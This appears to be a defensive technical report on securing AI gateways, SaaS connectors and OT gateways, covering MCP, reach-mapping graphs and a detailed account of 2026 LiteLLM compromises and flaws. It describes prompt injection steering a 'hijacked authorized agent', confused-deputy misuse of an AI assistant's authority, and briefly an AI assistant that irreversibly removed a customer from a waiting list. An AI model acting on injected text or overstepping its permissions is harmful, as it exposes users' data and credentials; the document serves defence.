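# Zero trust and network segmentation for AI gateways, SaaS connectors and OT gateways

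## Gateways, connectors and the zero-trust idea

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which being on a particular network is not enough to get access. Network segmentation is the older, complementary practice of dividing a network so that each part can reach only the parts it needs. Both matter most where one piece of software acts on many other systems on behalf of users or AI agents. That software usually holds credentials for all the systems behind it, so anyone who takes control of it can reach the same systems and data and take the same actions.

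These intermediaries fall into three kinds. An AI gateway is a proxy between applications or agents and the AI models or tools they use. A SaaS (software as a service) connector is an application with permission to read or change data in a cloud service such as Salesforce or Google Workspace. An OT (operational technology) gateway passes data or commands between office or cloud networks and the computers that run physical processes. The easiest way to see what they have in common is to follow one request through each and note, at every hop, which credential is in use and who can read the content.

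### Three requests

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent which of last month's invoices are overdue. The agent's application holds a virtual key, which the gateway issued to it in place of the model provider's real key. The application sends the question and the virtual key to the gateway over an encrypted connection that ends there. The gateway reads the request in plaintext, checks the virtual key, attaches the real key and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection to the provider, which also reads the text. Much of the appeal is that the application never receives the real key, so an operator can cut off one application without changing a key that all the others depend on.

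The model returns a tool call to look up invoices. The application sends this call to a gateway too, often the same one. The gateway finds its stored credential for the billing tool, calls the tool's server and reads the invoices that come back. The tool server holds another credential, for the billing database. The application then sends the invoices to the model through the gateway in the next prompt. By the end, the gateway has used two powerful credentials and read the question, the invoices and the answer, but the database may never have received the identity of the employee who asked.

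The pattern predates AI agents. *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments*, a 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an "egress gateway" that filters and logs calls leaving a group of services. The gateway can also present credentials to an outside partner so that the application never handles them.

The second request starts when a salesperson connects a sales tool to the company's customer records through OAuth, a standard for letting one application use another without sharing a password. The tool sends the salesperson's browser to an authorisation server that the cloud service trusts. The salesperson logs in there, reviews the access the tool is requesting and approves it, a step called consent. The server then issues the tool an access token, a string that represents a particular scope and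 lifetime of access. It may also issue a refresh token, which the tool can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that fetches someone's private photos. Before OAuth, the service would have needed the owner's password, and the owner could have revoked its access only by changing that password, which would have cut off every other application using it.

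That night the tool's server, in its vendor's cloud, presents the access token and downloads the records. Both the cloud service and the vendor can read the records in plaintext. The download requires neither the salesperson's password nor their second login factor, and the traffic goes from one cloud to another without passing through the company's firewall. Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the thieves who took tokens from Salesloft's Drift connector in 2025 didn't need any customer's password. A vendor with a thousand customers may hold a thousand sets of tokens.

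The third request comes from a cloud dashboard that shows the temperature of a tank in a plant. The OT gateway requests the reading from a controller beside the tank over an industrial protocol. Many older industrial protocols have neither passwords nor encryption. With such a protocol, the controller responds to any machine that can reach it, and anyone on that part of the network can read the reply. The gateway therefore needs only network access to the controller on the plant side. On the cloud side, it logs in to the cloud service with a key or certificate and sends the reading over an encrypted connection. The cloud service can read the data, and an engineer opens the dashboard with an ordinary login. A tank's temperature is seldom sensitive. The greater danger arises if the gateway also carries settings from the cloud to the plant, because the controller cannot distinguish a legitimate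 setting from a malicious one.

### How agents reach their tools

Much of the traffic between agents and tools now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced so that developers would not need separate code for each pairing of model and tool. Developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In MCP, the host is the application that the user sees. It creates clients that each connect to exactly one server, and the servers offer the tools. In a flight-booking example from *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), the model in the host interprets the request, the client gets a list of tools from the booking server and calls the flight search, and the host turns the results into a reply. An MCP gateway sits between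 clients and servers and gives agents one entry point to many servers.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture guide, each server is meant to receive little information. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server can inspect another. A gateway in front of all the servers undoes part of that isolation because it can read the calls to all of them. If it also sits in front of the model, it can read the conversation too.

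The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made every request self-contained. A request over HTTP must now name its operation and tool in headers so that gateways can route it without inspecting the body, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps gateways make access decisions request by request, but the headers omit the tool's arguments, so a gateway must still read the body to enforce a rule such as "refunds under 100 euros only".

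The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 uses OAuth for MCP servers that clients reach over HTTP, but makes authorisation optional. Under the specification, local servers that communicate over standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. Errico and colleagues cite a count by the security firm Knostic of more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication enabled.

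### Deciding each request

The standard reference on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020). They trace the idea to work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of relying on a single static defence around a large network. John Kindervag coined the name while at the research firm Forrester. Under the older model, an organisation defended its network's edge and gave people inside broad access, so an intruder who got past the edge met little further resistance.

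Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already inside the network. A request from the office network must therefore meet the same requirements as one from anywhere else. Access includes only the privileges the task needs, and access to one resource does not grant access to another. The decision to grant access also depends on the circumstances of the request, such as the state of the device, the time of day and the account's previous behaviour. The organisation can withdraw its approval during a session.

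How often each request gets its own decision varies. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but their principles call for granting access per session and allow for a check made "sometime recently". In NIST's more concrete 2023 guide, services prove their identity to each other when they open a connection, because repeating the proof for every call would slow applications too much. Connections may last as little as 15 to 30 minutes. The system checks on every request whether the user may act on the particular resource. This second check matters more for an intermediary, because a gateway's connection to a billing system may carry requests from hundreds of people.

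In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a separate policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues describe an employee who requests access to a human resources database from a laptop. Software on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point. If policy allows it, the decision point sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, then closes the channel when the work ends or a security event occurs. The instructions for opening and closing the channel travel separately from the data.

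Rose and colleagues call the area past the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. They compare it to the part of an airport past the security checkpoint, where everyone counts as screened and mingles freely. An enforcement point cannot apply rules to traffic that has already passed it, so the zone should be small and the enforcement point as close as possible to the resource it protects. An old database or a plant controller may be unable to work with its own gateway, in which case one gateway has to serve a whole group of resources. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that this gateway may not be able to protect each resource individually.

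### What segmentation stops

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from the first compromised machine to more valuable ones. On an undivided network, an intruder on a web server can try to reach the payroll database, the backup system and every laptop. Segmentation limits this movement by removing paths, so the web server can reach only its own database and perhaps a logging service. Attempts to reach anything else fail and appear in the logs.

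NIST's 2023 guide distinguishes network-tier rules from identity-tier rules. A network-tier rule lets one range of addresses call another on a given port. An identity-tier rule names the services themselves, and can limit the first to reading from the second under a single path. Network-tier rules break easily in cloud systems, where programs keep moving between machines. Identity-tier rules still apply after a program moves, but they need infrastructure that gives every service an identity it can prove cryptographically. The guide recommends combining the two, partly because an identity-tier rule can still block traffic that got through a network device someone overlooked.

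Neither tier protects against misuse of access that the rules permit. Rose and colleagues point out that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop may still open the employee database. The loss is bounded when the access belongs to one employee, but an intermediary's permitted access can include almost everything worth stealing and can join segments that have no direct path between them. Errico and colleagues write that network isolation protects little once a single agent may talk to several MCP servers, because the agent itself connects them.

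### The guard with all the keys

The central difficulty with intermediaries is that a gateway is often the enforcement point for the users and agents in front of it, but is also a client of the systems behind it, and frequently their most privileged one. If those systems accept whatever the gateway sends, on the assumption that it has already been checked, they form one large implicit trust zone. The organisation has then rebuilt the perimeter that zero trust was meant to remove, and the gateway on that perimeter holds the credentials for the systems inside.

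There is still a good case for gateways. Krakauer and Schaad (2026) note in *Where Does MCP Security End?* that no single MCP server can observe the others in a deployment, so detecting an unapproved server or tracing an attack across several of them requires monitoring from above the individual servers. Errico and colleagues, who work at companies that sell security and MCP products, propose a gateway as the single point of enforcement. Without a gateway, keys tend to be spread across dozens of applications. But none of this justifies configuring the billing system to trust everything the gateway sends.

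Rose and colleagues considered the risk that an attacker could subvert the decision-making components and open access that policy forbids. They advise configuring these components properly, monitoring them, and logging and auditing every change. That seems insufficient for an AI gateway, which parses untrusted text and stores other people's keys, and the compromises of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, show that the risk is practical. NIST's 2023 guide is stricter. It requires enforcement points that requests cannot bypass, that operators can verify, and that are independent of application code. An AI gateway that runs its tool integrations in the same process as its access checks would struggle to meet the last requirement.

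Checking the gateway's identity more carefully is not enough either. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" on shared scientific computing clusters, an AI agent that an attacker steers through text hidden in the data it reads. The agent passes authentication because its credentials are genuine, and it passes authorisation because its user has the necessary permissions. A hijacked gateway would pass the same checks, with the permissions of many users at once.

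### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to take over the intermediary if they can get it to use its authority on their behalf. A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy. Suppose a company's customers may each see only their own invoices, but its support assistant works through a gateway whose key gives access to all of them. If a customer asks for another customer's invoice by number, the gateway requests it with a valid key, the billing system returns it, and the customer receives it without having stolen a credential or broken into anything.

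Krakauer and Schaad credit the first example of the confused deputy problem to Hardy, and say that scoped authorisation solved it for ordinary programs by giving the deputy only the authority its task allows. They see no equivalent fix for a language model, which cannot reliably tell data from instructions and so remains open to prompt injection, text in its input that makes it follow an attacker's wishes. They also argue that a deputy with any chance of failure cannot satisfy zero trust. This asks too much of zero trust, which Rose and colleagues present as a way to reduce uncertainty that nobody can eliminate. It also matters where the access decision is made. If ordinary code outside the model checks whether a customer may see an invoice, the model is just another untrusted requester, and an attacker who confuses it gains access only to what the customer could already see.

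That check works only if the customer's identity reaches the billing system, but the gateway should not simply forward the customer's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the receiving system may wrongly assume that the intermediate server validated the token, and that its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. MCP servers must therefore accept only tokens issued for them and must not forward any others. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps the requirement to check whom a token is for. A gateway that follows these rules needs a different credential for the next hop, but using a single all-powerful key of its own would bring back the confused deputy problem. The billing system must be able to identify both the gateway and the customer it is calling for. Token exchange can supply both identities by replacing the customer's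 token with a narrower one issued for the billing system.

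## Mapping what an intermediary can reach

Before replacing a key that grants unrestricted access, an operator must know which keys the gateway holds and what each one can access. An intermediary's reach is the set of systems, data and actions available to whoever controls it. An operator can start with a spreadsheet, but needs a graph to find access several steps beyond what the spreadsheet lists.

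### The inventory

The first list should cover the intermediaries themselves, including those that nobody approved. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes companies where a team could set up an MCP server in an afternoon, and large organisations that went from none to dozens within a year. Approval records will miss many of these servers. Administrators of cloud services can usually see which applications users have connected through OAuth, and network logs show which machines contact model providers. In a plant, the search should also cover remote-access tools that equipment suppliers installed for maintenance.

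The operator then lists every credential that each intermediary holds, with its scope (what it permits), its lifetime and the person responsible for it. The operator should get the scope from the service that issued the credential, because setup instructions often specify more access than the intermediary needs. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. For 81.5% of them, the setup material specified more authority than the code appeared to need. For 47 servers, it specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these contained only code for reading and inserting rows. These figures describe published instructions and code, and companies may configure the servers more carefully. *MAP* also found real credentials written into the code of 46 servers, so the operator has to search source code as well as password vaults.

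The column for the responsible person often stays empty. Most organisations grant and remove access as people join, change jobs and leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this process doesn't cover service accounts, which belong to programs. An account created for a project and then forgotten can keep its access to customer data indefinitely.

The third list covers network routes, meaning every address the gateway can connect to and every place that can connect to it. Testing from the gateway's own machine catches routes that reading the firewall rules would miss. Some routes give access without any credential, such as a route to a plant controller that has no password. On many cloud platforms, a program can also fetch its host machine's credentials from a local network address, and those credentials then belong on the second list.

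Next, the operator records who can call the intermediary and who can administer it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers, of which 29% used static tokens or keys and 30.45% used OAuth. Many others exposed their tools with no authentication, including one intended for internal use, so trying to connect without credentials is a worthwhile test. The list of administrators should include anyone who can change the gateway's configuration, software or host machine, since they could use every key the gateway holds.

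Finally, the operator has to go tool by tool and mark each action as a read, a reversible write or an irreversible action. GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, and Errico and colleagues found tools for deleting files and logs alongside harmless ones for viewing proposed code changes. Some irreversible actions look like ordinary edits. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the change.

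The marks should cover credentials as well as tools. An attacker who misleads an agent can use only the tools the gateway offers, but one who takes over the gateway can use its credentials for anything they permit.

### From a list to a graph

In a reach graph, each caller, gateway, credential, machine and data store is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can read, use or control the second without a new access decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also uses the next access decision as the limit of the "blast radius", a common term for the damage one compromise can do. It describes a database incident in which a single credential gave access to both the live data and the backups. An operator should therefore mark a deletion as reversible only if the backup is outside the gateway's reach.

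The operator finds what the gateway can reach by following every arrow outward from it. If an arrow leads to readable data, the operator searches that data for passwords, keys and tokens, as thieves do with stolen support records. Each credential adds new arrows to follow, and the operator continues until the search finds nothing new.

Many arrows depend on two conditions, such as having a password and having a network route to the system that accepts it. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) handles this by deleting arrows that policy or network rules forbid. It also gives each scope of a service's credentials a separate node, so that a read-only token does not appear to grant administrative access.

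Security teams already use such graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access on Windows networks. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) discusses BloodHound, a popular tool that models the "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder uses each captured account or computer to capture the next. The defender tries to split the graph by removing a few arrows. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) assumes the defender can remove only a limited number of arrows, because some have to stay and others may need an audit first.

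A simple score helps in choosing which arrow to remove:

Score = sum, over every reachable resource, of (value of the resource × weight for the strongest access to it)

### An illustrative example

A hypothetical company runs a gateway for 800 users. The gateway holds four model-provider keys and offers thirty tools across six cloud services, and all six services accept the same service account. The company values each resource from 1 to 10 and gives reading a weight of 1, reversible writing 2 and irreversible actions 4. An engineer once pasted the production database's administrator password into a support ticket, and the database accepts connections from anywhere on the company network, including the gateway.

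| Resource | Tools | Value | Strongest access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and documents | 6 | 9 | Irreversible | 36 |
| Billing | 4 | 8 | Irreversible | 32 |
| Source code | 5 | 7 | Irreversible | 28 |
| Customer records | 6 | 8 | Write | 16 |
| Support tickets | 5 | 5 | Write | 10 |
| Data warehouse | 4 | 9 | Read | 9 |
| Four model-provider accounts | none | 1 each | Irreversible (spending) | 16 |
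| Production database, via the ticket | none | 10 | Irreversible | 40 |
| **Total** | **30** | | | **187** |

The arrow to remove first runs from the pasted password to the production database. Changing the password would lower the score by 40 points without disabling any tools, though the operator must first check whether any other program uses it. Deleting the ticket would be a weaker fix because someone may already have copied the password. Disconnecting mail and documents would lower the score by 36 points but disable six tools. Cutting the arrow from the gateway to the shared account would lower the score most, by 171 points, but would disable all thirty tools.

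The next easiest change is to remove the shared account's permission to delete source code repositories. None of the tools uses this permission, and removing it lowers the source code score from 28 to 14 and the total to 133. Further reductions would require the company to give up tools or change how the gateway acts for its users.

One such change is per-user delegation, in which the gateway calls each service with the permissions of the user who made the request. Suppose an intruder controls one ordinary employee's laptop. If the gateway uses the shared account without checking what each employee may do, the intruder can reach everything the tools can. The score is then 117 (the 133 minus 16 for the model-provider accounts, whose keys users never receive). If each employee may use about a twentieth of every service, delegation cuts the score to about 6. Delegation also lets the services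 record which employee requested each action.

Delegation helps much less if the intruder takes over the gateway. In the production gateway that Kumar and colleagues built, users' tokens stay on the gateway, which refreshes them when they expire. This keeps tokens off employees' machines but collects them in one place. In the invented company, the tokens of twenty employees could cover all six services if the employees' access did not overlap, so the score for a gateway takeover could remain at 133. To lower the score, the company would have to limit the number, scope and lifetime of the stored tokens.

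Some work also has no user who could delegate access to it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a program that compiles a team's calendar every night, which needs its own service account. To avoid becoming a confused deputy, their gateway checks that a person who triggers a tool running under a service account is entitled to use that account before it runs the tool.

### What the score hides

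The score depends heavily on the weights. The data warehouse is as valuable as mail and documents, but it has the lowest score of the six services because the gateway can only read it. A company can't retrieve data that a thief has copied, though, so it should probably treat reading confidential data as irreversible. That would raise the warehouse's score from 9 to 36, the same as mail and documents.

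*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) acknowledges that its graph-based measure can rate reading a resource and deleting it equally. Weighting each kind of access addresses that problem, but the paper also lists time, conditional approvals and delays in revoking access among its model's omissions. The simple score omits these too. It also gives a resource one step away the same weight as one that takes five difficult steps to reach, and it misses combinations, such as reading customer records and then sending those customers convincing fraudulent emails. Dividing one database into ten entries could also multiply its score. The score is therefore most useful for comparing the same gateway before and after a change.

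*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses similar numbers to set a limit. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1, each agent has a ceiling, and every action counts toward that ceiling. An agent's possible blast radius can never exceed that of the agent that delegated work to it. This limits the damage from a compromised sub-agent, but only as measured by the assigned weights, so a resource whose weight is too low remains a weak point.

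### How inventories go wrong

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more permissions as they gain features but keep them all when those features are removed. Access can also grow without anyone at the company making a change. Errico and colleagues report that almost all MCP hosts enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, so a remote server's update could let an agent delete repositories without the user's approval.

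Even regular reviews can miss patterns that develop between them. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied how the permissions of programs changed over time in one large organisation's Microsoft Azure cloud, and found persistent escalation patterns that no single snapshot revealed. Comparing new inventories with old ones would give an operator a better chance of noticing such patterns.

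Transitive access is harder to list because it runs through systems that the gateway has no credentials for. In the invented company, the gateway can write to the source code. If a deployment system uses its own production credentials to automatically install whatever appears there, anyone who controls the gateway may also control production. An inventory of only the gateway's own credentials would miss this, so the operator also has to check what each reachable system does with the data it receives.

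Unneeded permissions are also common. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions granted with those the code required in 789 applications built from small functions that Amazon's cloud runs on demand. On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. The excess was concentrated in 47.7% of the applications, and was far worse where developers had used wildcards, which grant many permissions with a single entry. Applications with one policy for all their functions had an overprivilege ratio of 95.94, against 3.60 for those with a policy per function. A gateway that runs thirty tools under one account resembles the applications with a single policy.

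The graph should include permissions an application doesn't need, because an attacker can use them even if the application never does. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8% of the applications held unnecessary permissions that could help an attacker gain further privileges. Each such permission may add arrows to resources the application has never touched. Usage logs can help an operator find permissions to remove, but a three-month log can miss a job that runs once a year.

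### What the 2026 joint guidance asks

The main government guidance on these problems is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its co-authors include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026, while CISA (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) dated their announcements 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July.

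*The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, describes knowing exactly what an agent can reach as the guidance's "core instruction" and a federal security requirement. This overstates the guidance. The agencies only make recommendations, and they do not explicitly tell organisations to map an agent's reach.

Several recommendations cover parts of such a map. The agencies advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, tie each identity to an approved role, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. They also recommend logging privilege changes, auditing them for drift, and classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In one of their scenarios, a company checks a procurement agent's broad permissions only at deployment, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then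 compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments.

The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from the registry. A forgotten key would then stop working, and anyone who still depends on it would have to come forward. An incomplete registry would cause outages, so it would be prudent to first spend a few weeks logging the requests that the rule would block.

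## How AI gateways have been compromised

Much of what is publicly known about attacks on AI gateways concerns LiteLLM, which gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. In 2026 attackers twice got malicious code into its published packages, and they exploited or probed at least four flaws in the software itself.

LiteLLM is prominent partly because it is popular and closely scrutinized. Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026) estimates, from data collected by the cloud security company Wiz, that about a third of cloud environments contain it. It was also a target at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to break into widely used software, and STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four complete attack chains that the firm prepared against LiteLLM. Other gateways may have cleaner records only because fewer people have looked for flaws in them. That could change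 quickly, because anyone could search a rival product's code with Claude Code, the AI coding agent that Shriki used on LiteLLM.

### Poisoned packages

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the uploads to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project ran in its automated build process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they then appear to have bypassed the project's release process and published directly to PyPI, without changing the project's public source code.

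The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys used to log in to servers, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives at startup. On a gateway, those variables often include the model providers' keys. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. One of the two versions also added a file that runs whenever Python starts, so the malware could steal secrets even if LiteLLM was never run.

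InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with discovering the attack. The discovery was partly luck, since a bug made the malware launch endless copies of itself and crash the machines it was meant to steal from unnoticed, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains. Willison (2026) recounts that McMahon confirmed the malicious code with help from Claude, which inspected a fresh download in an isolated container and suggested where to report it. Trend Micro attributes the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP and found that the malware also tried to install a back door and spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.

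Estimates of how long the compromised packages were live vary. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Snyk reports about three hours, from 10:39 to roughly 13:38 UTC, in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were gone by 16:00, and LiteLLM advises users to treat any installation before then as suspect. That longer window is the safer one for checking old build logs.

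InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads, and Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives an early estimate of around 500,000 stolen credentials. Neither number is a count of victims, because a single build server may hold dozens of credentials and an automated system may download a package without running it.

The compromise did not affect the official LiteLLM Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs. The image's build instructions pin dependencies, meaning they name the exact version of each one, and the image did not rely on the poisoned PyPI packages. People who installed LiteLLM without naming a version could receive the malicious release, as could people whose other software installed it that way for them. However, a pinned gateway also misses security fixes until someone changes the version, so an operator who pins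 needs to be able to move to a fixed release within a day.

A second attack, in October, began with a key that nobody had revoked. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool it used to run AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but left the key working. In October an attacker used it to enter the tool, itself an intermediary with far too much access, and take a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub. The attacker still published a malicious version, even though the project had rebuilt its release process after March with isolated environments and stronger checks.

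That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this fitted a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models at a victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

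### Flaws in the check on callers

A gateway has to check a caller's key before the caller is identified, so unauthenticated callers can always reach the code that checks keys. Two of LiteLLM's most serious flaws were in that code.

CVE-2026-42208, a publicly catalogued flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider's input runs as part of a database command. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42208* explains that LiteLLM inserted the caller's key into the text of a database query instead of passing it separately, so a false key could contain instructions for the database. An attacker needed no account, only a network route to a gateway running version 1.81.16 or later, before the fix in 1.83.7.

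In *CVE-2026-42208*, a report for the security company Sysdig, Clark found that attackers first tried to exploit the flaw within 36 hours of its appearance in GitHub's database of security advisories. They went straight to the tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and configuration. Rapid7 adds that an attacker might also have been able to change the data. If so, they could presumably have issued themselves a working virtual key.

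A copy of LiteLLM's database may be less useful to an attacker than control of the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a server takeover exposes the secrets that decrypt LiteLLM's stored credentials, which suggests that an attacker with only the database would find some of those credentials encrypted. Leaving them unchanged after a theft would still be reckless.

CVE-2026-59822 affected LiteLLM's MCP gateway. The gateway accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens meant for outside services such as GitHub. When a token failed the check for a LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as a token for an outside service and let the caller in, so a one-character token was enough. Shriki confirmed that hundreds of internet-facing gateways were vulnerable. The caller could reach only the MCP servers that the organisation had opened to every user, a setting that LiteLLM's documentation recommends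 for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. But if the organisation had also opened a database query tool to every user, a stranger could run queries.

An operator who waited for a CVE before updating would still have been exposed to this second flaw when attackers exploited it. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), LiteLLM released a fix in April, Wiz saw attackers exploit the flaw on 7 July, and the CVE appeared on 8 July. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. An operator who waited for that listing would have been exposed for eight weeks after the attack, even though routine updates would have installed the fix ten weeks before it.

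Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* recorded the first probes of another flaw, CVE-2026-40217, on 15 April, the day its fix came out. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* advises operators to assume an exploit already exists when a patch arrives, because attackers study fixes to open-source software as soon as the changes appear in the code.

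### Running commands as the gateway

Some MCP servers are programs that run on the same machine as the gateway. LiteLLM let users test the settings for such a server before saving them, and the test started whatever program the settings named. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with a valid login run commands of their choice on the gateway. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the Starlette web framework that LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a login. An outsider who could reach a vulnerable gateway could combine the two flaws to take control of it.

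Wiz runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. On its LiteLLM honeypots, attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Their program also replied as a genuine MCP server would, so the connection test appeared to succeed. Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks combining the two flaws. It also warns that any product that tests an MCP configuration by running the command in it has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test.

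Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) describes an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway in much more detail. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers probably entered through the gateway's exposed interface. It says the evidence is consistent with their having used the two flaws, but does not confirm that they did. The attackers' commands ran from the gateway's own process.

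The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables and picked out provider keys, the LiteLLM master key, passwords and the gateway's database connection details. The malware tried three transfer tools in turn to send these out, in case one was missing or blocked. The attackers then installed a disguised program, checked the machine for rival miners and removed the scheduled tasks that kept those miners running. They used the stolen connection details to log in to the gateway's database and copy its tables of models and virtual keys. Finally, they added their own login key to a service account so that they could return even after the operator fixed the original flaw.

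Microsoft recommends putting the database behind a private network address and limiting the permissions of the gateway's database account. Both measures are sensible and would stop a thief from using the stolen connection details elsewhere on the internet. However, they would probably not have stopped this theft, because the attackers connected from the gateway using its own account, and the gateway must be able to read those tables to work.

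Microsoft also recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables. This would defeat malware that only reads the environment, and a store can record each time the gateway fetches a key. But a gateway must have a provider's key in memory when it uses it, and attackers on Wiz's decoys extracted LiteLLM's master key directly from the running program. Limiting where the gateway may send data would help more, since both the theft and the mining depended on connections to the attackers' servers or mining pools.

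Microsoft found similar aims in attacks on two other products. In RAGFlow, which lets AI models search an organisation's documents, attackers inserted code that copied each provider key as a user entered it. A company that changed its keys without first removing that code would have exposed the new keys too. In Kestra, which automates workflows, attackers reached the control interface for the machine's containers and read the environment variables of other programs running there.

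### Ordinary users and the gateway's authority

CVE-2026-84377 is a clear case of the confused deputy problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes how any logged-in user could add routing settings to a request and make the gateway send a model call to an address the user controlled. The gateway attached the provider's key, as it does for every model call, so the user received the key. The user could also make the gateway send requests to internal services that only the gateway could reach.

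LiteLLM had checks meant to block such settings, but they missed some of them, as well as equivalent values nested in other fields of a request. A list of forbidden settings works only if it covers every form in which a user might write them. It would be safer to bind each stored key to its provider's address and drop the key whenever the destination changes. An egress allowlist, which lists the only outside destinations a system may contact, would add a barrier that doesn't depend on LiteLLM's code.

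The official severity is 6.5 out of 10 (medium), which assumes the damage is confined to the gateway. But the stolen keys give access to accounts at other companies, and changing that one assumption raises the score to 7.7 (high). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw as of 1 December and suggests upgrading "when convenient". That may suit a team of five who all have the provider keys anyway. But in a company with hundreds of gateway users, an attacker would need only one employee's virtual key, so upgrading to 1.88.6, 1.96.2 or a later fixed release is more urgent.

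Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attackers' attempts to steal secrets from LiteLLM gateways by abusing a feature that tests connections to model providers. If an attempt succeeded, the gateway would send one of its own secrets to the attacker while reporting a successful test. In Zenity's tests, the attack worked on gateways that had no master key or still used the example key from LiteLLM's documentation.

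Other flaws let users give themselves more privileges. The Hacker News describes a chain of three flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the server. In the first, a user creating a virtual key could list the gateway functions it would open, and LiteLLM saved the list without checking it against the user's role. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reported the chain, which the company rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and version 1.83.14-stable fixed it in May. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes CVE-2026-35029, which let an account meant only to view the gateway's settings change them.

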